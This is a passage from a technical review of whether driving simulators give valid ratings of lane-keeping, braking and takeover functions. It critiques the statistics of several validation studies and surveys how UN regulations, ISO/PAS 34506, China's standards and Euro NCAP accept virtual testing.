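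Wei and colleagues report several medium-sized effects. For functional performance, one of the main criteria, r was 0.23 for lane departure avoidance and 0.32 for lane keeping assist. Effects were also medium-sized for how far the car overshot the lane marking, and for the strength and oscillation of lane keeping assist. They recommend further study but still count these criteria as having absolute validity.

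The overall result is even less informative. A p-value of 0.1687 corresponds to a z of about 1.38, which with an r of 0.0573 implies about 577 pairs of ratings, or 26 per driver. The calculation thus treats 26 pairs of ratings from one driver as if they came from 26 different drivers. It also combines unlike criteria, so a lower score for a weaker intervention can cancel out a higher score for better reproducibility.

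The large number of criteria also makes the significant results less certain. In 26 comparisons at the 10% level, two or three significant differences would appear by chance even if the simulator were perfect. Using 10% instead of the usual 5% makes the study a stricter test of the simulator, because differences are easier to find, but it cannot make up for a small sample.

### An equivalence test with 22 drivers

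Himmels and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which a simulator passes only if the data rule out a difference between the simulator and the car larger than a set tolerance. For ratings, that tolerance must be based on the decision the ratings will inform. If engineers would retune a function after its rating changed by one point, the simulator's error should be smaller than one point, and they need to set that limit before they see the data.

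In the simplest version, researchers subtract each driver's car rating from the same driver's simulator rating. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the average difference:

d ± t·s/√n

Here d is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and t is 1.72 for 22 drivers. The simulator passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method uses two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end of the tolerance.

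Suppose, with invented numbers, that 22 drivers rate a function 0.6 points lower in the simulator on average, and that the tolerance is one point either way. The result depends on how much the differences vary from driver to driver:

| | Differences vary widely | Differences vary little |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the differences | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary test for a difference | p = 0.17 | p = 0.01 |
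| 90% interval | −1.33 to 0.13 | −0.97 to −0.23 |
| Equivalent within one point | Not shown | Yes |

In the first case, the ordinary test gives almost the same p-value as Wei and colleagues' overall result. By their reasoning, the simulator would have absolute validity, yet the ratings could be 1.33 points too low. In the second case, the usual method would reject the simulator because the ordinary test finds a clear difference, but the difference is small enough that engineers could still use the simulator.

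A sample of 22 drivers is also small for this purpose. With a standard deviation of 2, the simulator would pass only about 47% of the time even if the true difference were zero. Raising that to 80% would take about 36 drivers. Wei and colleagues' ratings were not normally distributed, which calls for a rank-based interval, but the reasoning is the same.

### Matching variances, correlations and the order of the drives

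Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample limits their statistical power. They argue that its size is in line with similar studies, that expert drivers are scarce, and that experts rate more consistently than ordinary drivers. They also checked whether widely scattered ratings could have hidden a difference between car and simulator. For the criteria they checked, the standard deviations of the ratings were 19% to 44% of the averages, which they consider low to moderate, and another test found no significant difference in variance between car and simulator. They take the equal medians and variances together as confirmation of absolute validity.

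The matching variances are weak evidence that drivers judge the function the same in the simulator and in the car. If every driver rated it two points lower in the simulator, the variances would still match. The chance of detecting a difference depends on how much the gap between each driver's two ratings varies across drivers, and that variation can be large or small even when the two sets of ratings have equal variance.

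For the three criteria that differed, Wei and colleagues claim relative validity because ratings in the car and in the simulator had a moderate to strong correlation. Drivers who gave high marks in one place tended to give high marks in the other. For example, three drivers who rate a function 5, 7 and 9 in the car and 4, 6 and 8 in the simulator would produce a perfect correlation, which shows that the stricter drivers are stricter in both places. Relative validity requires comparing at least two versions of a function in both places, but the Kempten drivers rated only one version of each function.

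All participants also drove the car before the simulator. Those who remembered their marks may have repeated them, which would bring the averages closer together and raise the correlation. Familiarity could also have the opposite effect, for instance if a function seemed more predictable the second time. The study cannot separate these effects from that of the simulator.

Böhle and colleagues also had drivers try the car before the simulator in their 2025 study of steering feedback at Kempten, partly because the simulator used data measured during each driver's lap in the reference car. The researchers prepared these data while the driver returned from the lap. The driver then tried four versions of the simulator in random order without knowing which was which. The random order makes the comparison between the four versions fair, but the car always came first. In a study like Wei and colleagues',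 half of the drivers could start in the simulator.

### What lies behind the overall ratings

Engineers cannot adjust "perceived safety" directly, so they need to know which details it depends on. Wei and colleagues used regression to calculate R², the share of the variation in a main rating that each detailed rating under it accounts for.

Some of the links were almost identical in the car and the simulator. For lane departure avoidance, reproducibility explained 56% of the variation in perceived safety in the car and 60% in the simulator. The links for lane keeping assist were also mostly consistent. In both settings, how well the assist steered along with the driver, how far it let the car stray and how reproducible it was each explained 44% to 59% of the variation in the corresponding main rating.

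Other correlations appeared only in the simulator or only in the car. Drivers who were less satisfied with how far lane departure avoidance let the car overshoot the marking also felt less safe in the simulator (R² = 0.42), but not in the car (R² = 0.00). The rating of functional performance was linked to the handover of control in the car, but to the vehicle's angle at the end of the intervention in the simulator. Although the average ratings did not differ significantly, an engineer trying to improve this rating would therefore have worked on the handover after the road test and on the angle after the simulator test.

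Some of these contrasts may be chance. The final angle, for example, only just missed significance in the car (R² = 0.17, p = 0.0565). The gap between 0.00 and 0.42 is harder to dismiss as chance. In an earlier pilot study, according to *Virtuality Meets Reality* (Wei, 2025), drivers in a small fixed simulator judged the movement and torque of the steering wheel, and how quickly the car's position changed, better than the position itself. Overshoot is a matter of position, so drivers may perceive it differently in the simulator, which could explain the gap.

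### Comfort of automated lane changes and braking

Wei and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons with larger samples. The first is Bellem and colleagues' comfort study. Of its 72 participants, 28 rode in a Mercedes that drove itself on a 280-metre test track, and 44 sat in Daimler's moving simulator, 22 with each of two motion settings. Everyone experienced six versions of a lane change and six versions of braking behind a slower car, and rated each from 1 to 7. The simulator's motion platform received the accelerations measured on the track, so errors in a vehicle dynamics model could not affect the result.

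Because each person rated six versions, the researchers could test two things separately: whether comfort was higher or lower overall in the simulator, and whether the pattern across the six versions changed. They obtained these p-values:

| Motion setting | Manoeuvre | Overall level | Pattern across versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% sideways, 60% forwards and backwards | Lane change | 0.17 | 0.16 |
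| 50% sideways, 60% forwards and backwards | Braking | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 100% sideways, 17% forwards and backwards | Lane change | 0.005 | below 0.0001 |
| 100% sideways, 17% forwards and backwards | Braking | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the simulator reproduced sideways motion at full strength, even a small increase in acceleration during the lane change reduced comfort sharply, while on the track it reduced comfort only mildly. Engineers using that setting would have made their lane changes gentler than customers needed. Bellem and colleagues suspect that people underestimate speed in a simulator and that full-strength motion therefore feels too strong for what they see.

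Their conclusion that the weaker setting has absolute validity is again based on non-significant differences, this time between separate groups of people. The evidence for relative validity is better than in the Kempten study because it covers six versions of each manoeuvre.

The two studies also point to different motion settings. Bellem and colleagues recommend 50% to 60% of the real motion. At Kempten, sideways motion was set to 75%, and drivers still felt too little jerk. Bellem's passengers rated the comfort of a whole lane change, while Kempten's professional drivers rated brief steering corrections. A platform set up for one of these tasks may therefore give misleading results for the other.

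### Emergency braking in a fixed simulator

The second comparison concerns a function that brakes automatically to avoid hitting the car ahead. Jentsch and Bullinger describe it in the *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society Europe Chapter* (edited by de Waard, Sauer and colleagues, 2015). They collected data from 79 people on a test track and 85 others in a fixed simulator with a 180° picture. The function had six versions, which combined three braking patterns with two warning times. It braked at 4 m/s², at 7 m/s², or at 4 m/s² for the first 0.7 seconds and then at 7 m/s². The acoustic warning came either with the braking or half a second before it.

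The participants first experienced one version in several situations. In one of these, at 60 km/h, the target ahead braked unexpectedly while they were doing a distracting task. At the end, they compared all six versions while driving towards a stationary target at 50 km/h.

People rated the function, the danger and overall acceptance almost the same in the simulator and in the car. Behaviour differed more. People in the simulator drove 3 to 5 km/h faster, which Jentsch and Bullinger attribute to the speedometer, since a real one shows more than the true speed. They also braked later and kept a longer time gap to the car ahead. On the track, people often tried to swerve during the emergency braking, but nobody did in the simulator.

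It is surprising that the ratings agreed, because a fixed simulator cannot press the driver into the seat belt, so braking at 4 m/s² and at 7 m/s² differ only in what the driver sees and hears. Jentsch and Bullinger suggest that most people were so enthusiastic about a car that brakes by itself that they rated it very highly everywhere and may not have noticed its disadvantages or the differences between versions. If nearly everybody gives high marks in both places, the averages will agree even when the simulator leaves out something important. The study supports using a fixed simulator to find out whether people welcome such a function, but not to choose how hard it should brake.

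### Later comparisons

More recent studies have begun to use statistics that can support a claim of equality. *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* (2024) describes a BMW study that compared acceptance of and trust in level 2 automation on a country road, in a test vehicle and in a simulator, and used Bayesian methods to test for equivalence. The researchers also checked the vehicle dynamics model and compared how the automation controlled the real and simulated cars. These checks matter because differences in drivers' ratings may come from the car's behaviour rather than from the screens or the motion.

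Himmels, Buchner and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of Driver Assistance Systems in Driving Simulators*, compared driver assistance in real driving with two simulators. Using two simulators helps separate the faults of one installation from those of simulators in general. To study passenger comfort, Colmenares, Asua and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Driving Simulator for Comfort Assessment*, reproduced a varied journey instead of single manoeuvres so that they could relate measured motion to passengers' impressions.

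### Comparing versions, early tuning and final release

Comparing versions of a function is the safest use of simulator ratings, because it requires only relative validity. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) is a typical case. It tested whether 43 people driving in a simulator were more satisfied and intervened less with a version of a function that adapted to the driver than with one that did not.

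A simulator can rank two versions correctly and still mislead if its error is larger for one than for the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people in a car rate a gentle lane change 6 and a brisk one 5, while people in a simulator with overly strong motion rate them 5.8 and 3. The ranking is right, but the brisk version appears almost three points worse instead of one. An engineer who would accept one point less comfort for a quicker lane change would wrongly reject it. Before relying on such comparisons, a team should have drivers rate at least a gentle and a strong version in both the simulator and a car.

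*Validation of a Moving Base Driving Simulator for Subjective Assessments* (2017) tried something similar for steering feel and handling, using several vehicle set-ups and models that the researchers had checked against tests with steering robots. But only two drivers completed the simulator trials, as Wei and colleagues point out, so the researchers could compare only the direction of the ratings.

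Early tuning in the simulator is also reasonable, especially for lane keeping assist on straight roads, where the same details shaped drivers' opinions in the simulator and in the car. Engineers can find a function that oscillates or steers against the driver long before a prototype exists. Absolute settings need more care. If drivers prefer a steering torque of 3 Nm in the car and the simulator makes it feel 20% weaker, they will ask for 3.75 Nm in the simulator, and the function will then pull too hard on the road. The Kempten drivers' ratings of lane departure avoidance suggest an error in this direction but do not show its size in newton-metres.

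The evidence is too weak to rely on the simulator for the final release. Wei and colleagues see potential for fine-tuning in the simulator, but they tested only straight roads and say that bends of different radii at different speeds still need validation. They also say that studies of customer acceptance need ordinary drivers. Wei's dissertation states that the simulator cannot yet replace final tuning by professional drivers in physical prototypes, and recommends using it in earlier phases.

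In a more direct test of tuning, one team of engineers would tune a function in the simulator and another would tune it in the car. Drivers would then rate both versions on the road without knowing which was which. Neither the Kempten study nor the two earlier comparisons included such a test. Until one succeeds for a particular function, engineers should expect to readjust that function in a real car before approving it for sale.

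## What standards and approval rules accept

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new model. An authority examines the design and the evidence, and an independent testing organisation, called a technical service, often carries out the tests. Neither built the carmaker's simulator, so the carmaker has to give them good reasons to believe the simulator's results.

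### What makes a simulation credible

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes principles for judging a virtual toolchain, the regulators' term for a virtual test environment. The principles concern five properties. The last column applies them, with invented examples, to a simulator for takeover tests:

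| Property | What the manufacturer has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the toolchain can simulate, and the risks of relying on it | Dry motorways at 80 to 130 km/h, but no snow |
| Accuracy | How closely it reproduces measured data | The simulated car meets the ISO 19364 tolerances |
| Correctness | Whether its data and algorithms are sound | Halving the time step barely changes the car's path |
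| Usability | What training its users need, and how well the company manages its use | Operators know when a missed deadline spoils a run |
| Fitness for purpose | Whether it suits this function and its operating conditions | Drivers can see behind them before they change lanes |

An authority needs to know how large the model's error is, as well as whether the model passed a check. Suppose a function must keep the car at least 30 cm from the lane marking, and the simulated car comes within 38 cm. If the simulation could be wrong by 10 cm, the real car might come within 28 cm and fail. The manufacturer then needs a more accurate model or a test in the real car.

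According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, a draft UN regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to document their simulation toolchain's scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They must also estimate its numerical error and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft sets no minimum level of realism, but quality must be in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and so benefits from strict requirements.

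Validation applies only to the version that the engineers validated. If a software update changes the tyre model, they have to repeat the comparison or show that the change doesn't affect the result. *The trustworthiness of test environments*, from the automotive testing standards association ASAM, adds that tools for testing safety-critical decisions also need qualification under ISO 26262, which means specifying what each tool is for and showing that it does that job. ASAM also recommends calibrating the hardware regularly.

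In *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*, Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues describe the usual validation method as a back-to-back comparison with proving-ground tests, which have uncertainties of their own. In Drechsler and colleagues' repeated braking test, for example, the real Smart's final position had a standard deviation of 16 cm, so a single run could not confirm that a simulation was accurate to 10 cm.

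### Stability control as the earlier case

Regulators accepted simulation for electronic stability control long before they wrote rules for automated driving. Under UN Regulation 140, a manufacturer tests one version of a vehicle type physically and can then use simulation to show that other versions comply. The manufacturer must first validate the simulation against physical tests with the same manoeuvre, the sine with dwell.

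One second after the steering movement ends, the yaw rate may be no more than 35% of its earlier peak, and after 1.75 seconds no more than 20%. A car that peaked at 40° per second must therefore be turning at no more than 14° per second at the first check and 8° per second at the second. In the runs with larger steering angles, a car of up to 3.5 tonnes must also have moved at least 1.83 m sideways 1.07 seconds after the steering began. This prevents a car from passing just because it barely responds to the steering.

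Simulation suits this test because the steering is prescribed and the result is a few numbers. The test is a useful precedent for accepting a vehicle dynamics model, but a much weaker one for a takeover study, in which the result is the person's response.

### ISO/PAS 34506

On 7 October 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying the virtual test environments used to evaluate automated driving systems (ISO, 2026). In standards and regulations, "automated driving systems" means functions at levels 3 to 5, so the document does not cover lane keeping assist. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the work, and that Transport Canada funded the underlying research.

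The scheme has three levels of qualification:

- The performance of the simulation environment.
- The process by which its makers developed it.
- The way engineers use it.

An environment could do well on one level and badly on another. For instance, its results might match track data even though nobody recorded how the engineers tuned the tyre model. Or a well-documented environment might give misleading results because a test team used it to simulate wet roads after validating it only for dry ones.

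The scheme does not cover the validation of individual models, such as sensor or vehicle dynamics models, so engineers still need checks like those in ISO 19364 and ISO 19365. It also does not assess the driving system itself.

ISO uses a publicly available specification (PAS) to publish quickly, and it requires less agreement than a full International Standard. Within six years, ISO must turn the specification into another kind of document or withdraw it. Manufacturers can use ISO/PAS 34506 to support an application under the new UN rules, but Highways News notes that it does not replace their requirements.

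It is less clear whether the standard covers simulators with human drivers. Its published scope includes open-loop configurations, in which the function's outputs do not affect its later inputs, and closed-loop configurations, in which they do. A driving simulator is a closed loop, but the scope does not mention human drivers. An earlier draft on ISO's website listed model-in-the-loop (where the function is itself still a model) and software-, hardware- and vehicle-in-the-loop as examples, but not driver-in-the-loop.

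On a cautious reading, engineers can use the scheme for the technical part of a driving simulator but should not treat it as proof of behavioural validity.

### UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two closely related texts on automated driving systems in June 2026. One of them, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that use type approval under a 1958 agreement. United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It can enter into force at the end of January 2027.

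Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes such regulations as non-binding templates. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the text. A member that cannot do so must explain why in writing.

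Both regulations require a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, the kind of driver modelled in UN Regulation 157. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces reports from the UN meetings, explains that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

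Manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world tests. The tests must reasonably cover the conditions in which the system should operate, including their boundaries, and must include normal driving, critical situations and failures. The authority then checks whether the tests' combined coverage supports the manufacturer's claims. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several of the relevant paragraphs.

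The manufacturer largely decides how to divide testing between simulation, test tracks and public roads. It could simulate a sensor failure in thousands of traffic situations, measure the resulting emergency stop on a track, and use public roads to look for situations that nobody had thought to simulate. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, reads the text as allowing one kind of test to cover what another misses. But simulation cannot fully replace track and road tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the credibility requirement as covering simulation toolchains, track tests and real-world tests.

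The authority also runs its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's evidence. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance that would allow these tests to be virtual, provided they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). An authority that used the manufacturer's toolchain could repeat the manufacturer's modelling errors, so a virtual test would be weaker confirmation than a track test for anything that depends on tyre grip.

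The guidance was still unfinished in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for its possible adoption, about two months after Regulation 185 can enter into force. The first applicants may therefore have to prepare their evidence without the guidance.

### Where other rules still require a real car

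*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which covers level 3 lane keeping, allows manufacturers to use simulation to verify the safety concept, especially for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or road. They must show that the tool is valid for the scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests. The regulation also requires tests with a real car, including one in which another vehicle cuts in.

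Under Regulation 157, if the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the system must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting its emergency stopping manoeuvre, except after a severe failure. In Eriksson's simulator experiment, where drivers were under no time pressure, the slowest takeovers took more than 20 seconds. A system that waited only the minimum 10 seconds would have begun to stop before those drivers resumed control.

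UN Regulation 171 applies to driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. One annex specifies physical tests, and the next sets out how to judge the credibility of a virtual toolchain. A manufacturer can therefore use simulation results as additional evidence but still has to present a real car.

The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles lists many test scenarios, from parking to motorway driving. Most involve no takeover because nobody in the car has to be ready to drive. The exception is a test of the transition between manual and fully automated modes, for vehicles that have both. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published an interpretation of the regulation, with an appendix on assessing virtual toolchains.

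Automatic emergency braking has the clearest division between real and virtual tests. Foretellix's *Virtual Testing Gains Regulatory Ground* describes a framework under which manufacturers must carry out at least 30% of the required tests physically, with at least one for each relevant variant of a scenario. If an approval needed 40 tests covering 15 variants, at least 15 would have to be physical, even though 30% of 40 is only 12. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the responsible UN working party also adopted a proposal to allow virtual tests for heavy vehicles.

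UN experts are discussing how to extend virtual testing to other vehicle regulations. At a workshop in May 2026, most participants wanted to start from the text on automated driving systems, and the group wanted virtual tests to remain an alternative to physical ones (GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026)). A later workshop left several issues open, including credibility levels, the qualifications that authorities need, and safety margins, so there is no common answer yet to how much margin the car in the 38 cm example should have.

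### China and Euro NCAP

China has a mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, the level 2 functions that control steering and speed together. 51WORLD's *智驾L2/L3强标实施倒计时！SimOne构建高可信准入验证体系* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued it on 27 June 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A second standard, for automated driving systems, has a proposed start date of 1 July 2027. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the corresponding national rule builds on the draft global regulation but adds more detailed provisions.

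51WORLD sells simulation software and has prepared 136 test scenarios for the first standard and 890 for the second. To support the credibility of the results, its software compares the speed, yaw rate, and acceleration in both directions of simulated and real cars. It also checks how precisely a virtual camera reproduces the geometry of a real one. Carmakers can use these tools to prepare for approval, but a supplier's scenario library does not show that the authorities will accept virtual runs in place of track tests. The comparisons cover the car and its sensors, but not the driver's response.

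Euro NCAP awards safety ratings and does not approve cars for sale, so it can set different conditions. Its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing*, first issued in March 2025, requires virtual sensors to have the same position, range and viewing angles as the real ones. The function's algorithm should be similar to the one in the car. The vehicle dynamics model can be simplified if it keeps the characteristics that matter in the scenario. The results also have to meet qualification and acceptance criteria.

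The protocol allows manufacturers to assume perfect perception. A test run this way, like one that uses an object list, checks the function's decisions but not whether the real sensors would detect a pedestrian.

### Where results with drivers can enter a safety case

UN Regulation 185 and the global regulation also cover users of the automated driving system. According to Inside Global Tech, the system must manage the transition between automated and manual driving and include safeguards against foreseeable misuse. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* adds that a system that relies on a person to take over must check that they are ready before handing over control. An amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that one paragraph of Regulation 185 refers to the user's gaze towards the area relevant to the driving task.

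Software tests can support only part of these claims. Engineers can use recorded video to test whether a camera correctly detects where someone is looking. But to find out whether a person who has just looked up is ready to drive, they need to test people who have to take over while doing something else.

Safeguards against misuse can cause problems that only a test with people would reveal. One safeguard in Inside Global Tech's overview is to disable the manual controls while the system is driving, so that an accidental knock on the steering wheel doesn't affect the car. But drivers in Wang and Zhou's recordings often began to brake or steer before the function switched off. A driver with that habit might turn a disabled wheel, feel no response and turn it further, just as the system returns control. Engineers can safely find out in a simulator how often this happens.

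A simulator session with a human driver can be useful even if the simulator lacks absolute validity. Regulation 185 requires a documented method for identifying scenarios, and an unexpected mistake by one driver can supply a new scenario for thousands of software tests. The manufacturer needs stronger validation to claim that a certain share of drivers will cope.

The rules seem unlikely to prescribe how many drivers such a claim requires. When the European Commission revised its proposed guidance on testing the fallback response (what happens when the system can't continue driving), it removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample. Under the revised version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), whether the tests are sufficient depends on their scope, and the manufacturer explains its choice of scenarios and their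 number. This gives manufacturers flexibility but does not make small samples more informative.

A manufacturer might claim that at least 90% of users resume control safely within 10 seconds when the lane markings disappear. It could support the claim by testing 29 randomly chosen drivers in a simulator, provided they all succeed at their first, unexpected takeover request. Qualification under ISO/PAS 34506 could help show that the simulated road and car were adequate. For its safety case, the manufacturer would still need evidence that people respond to the request in the simulator as they would in a real car. It could get some of this evidence by repeating a milder version of the scenario on a closed track, with a safety driver, and comparing the takeovers with those in the simulator.

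A good match in the mild version would not prove that drivers also respond realistically in the dangerous one, so the authority would still be assuming this when it grants approval. However, manufacturers must monitor their systems after sale and report significant safety events. If they also record ordinary takeovers, they can check the simulator's estimate against what customers do.
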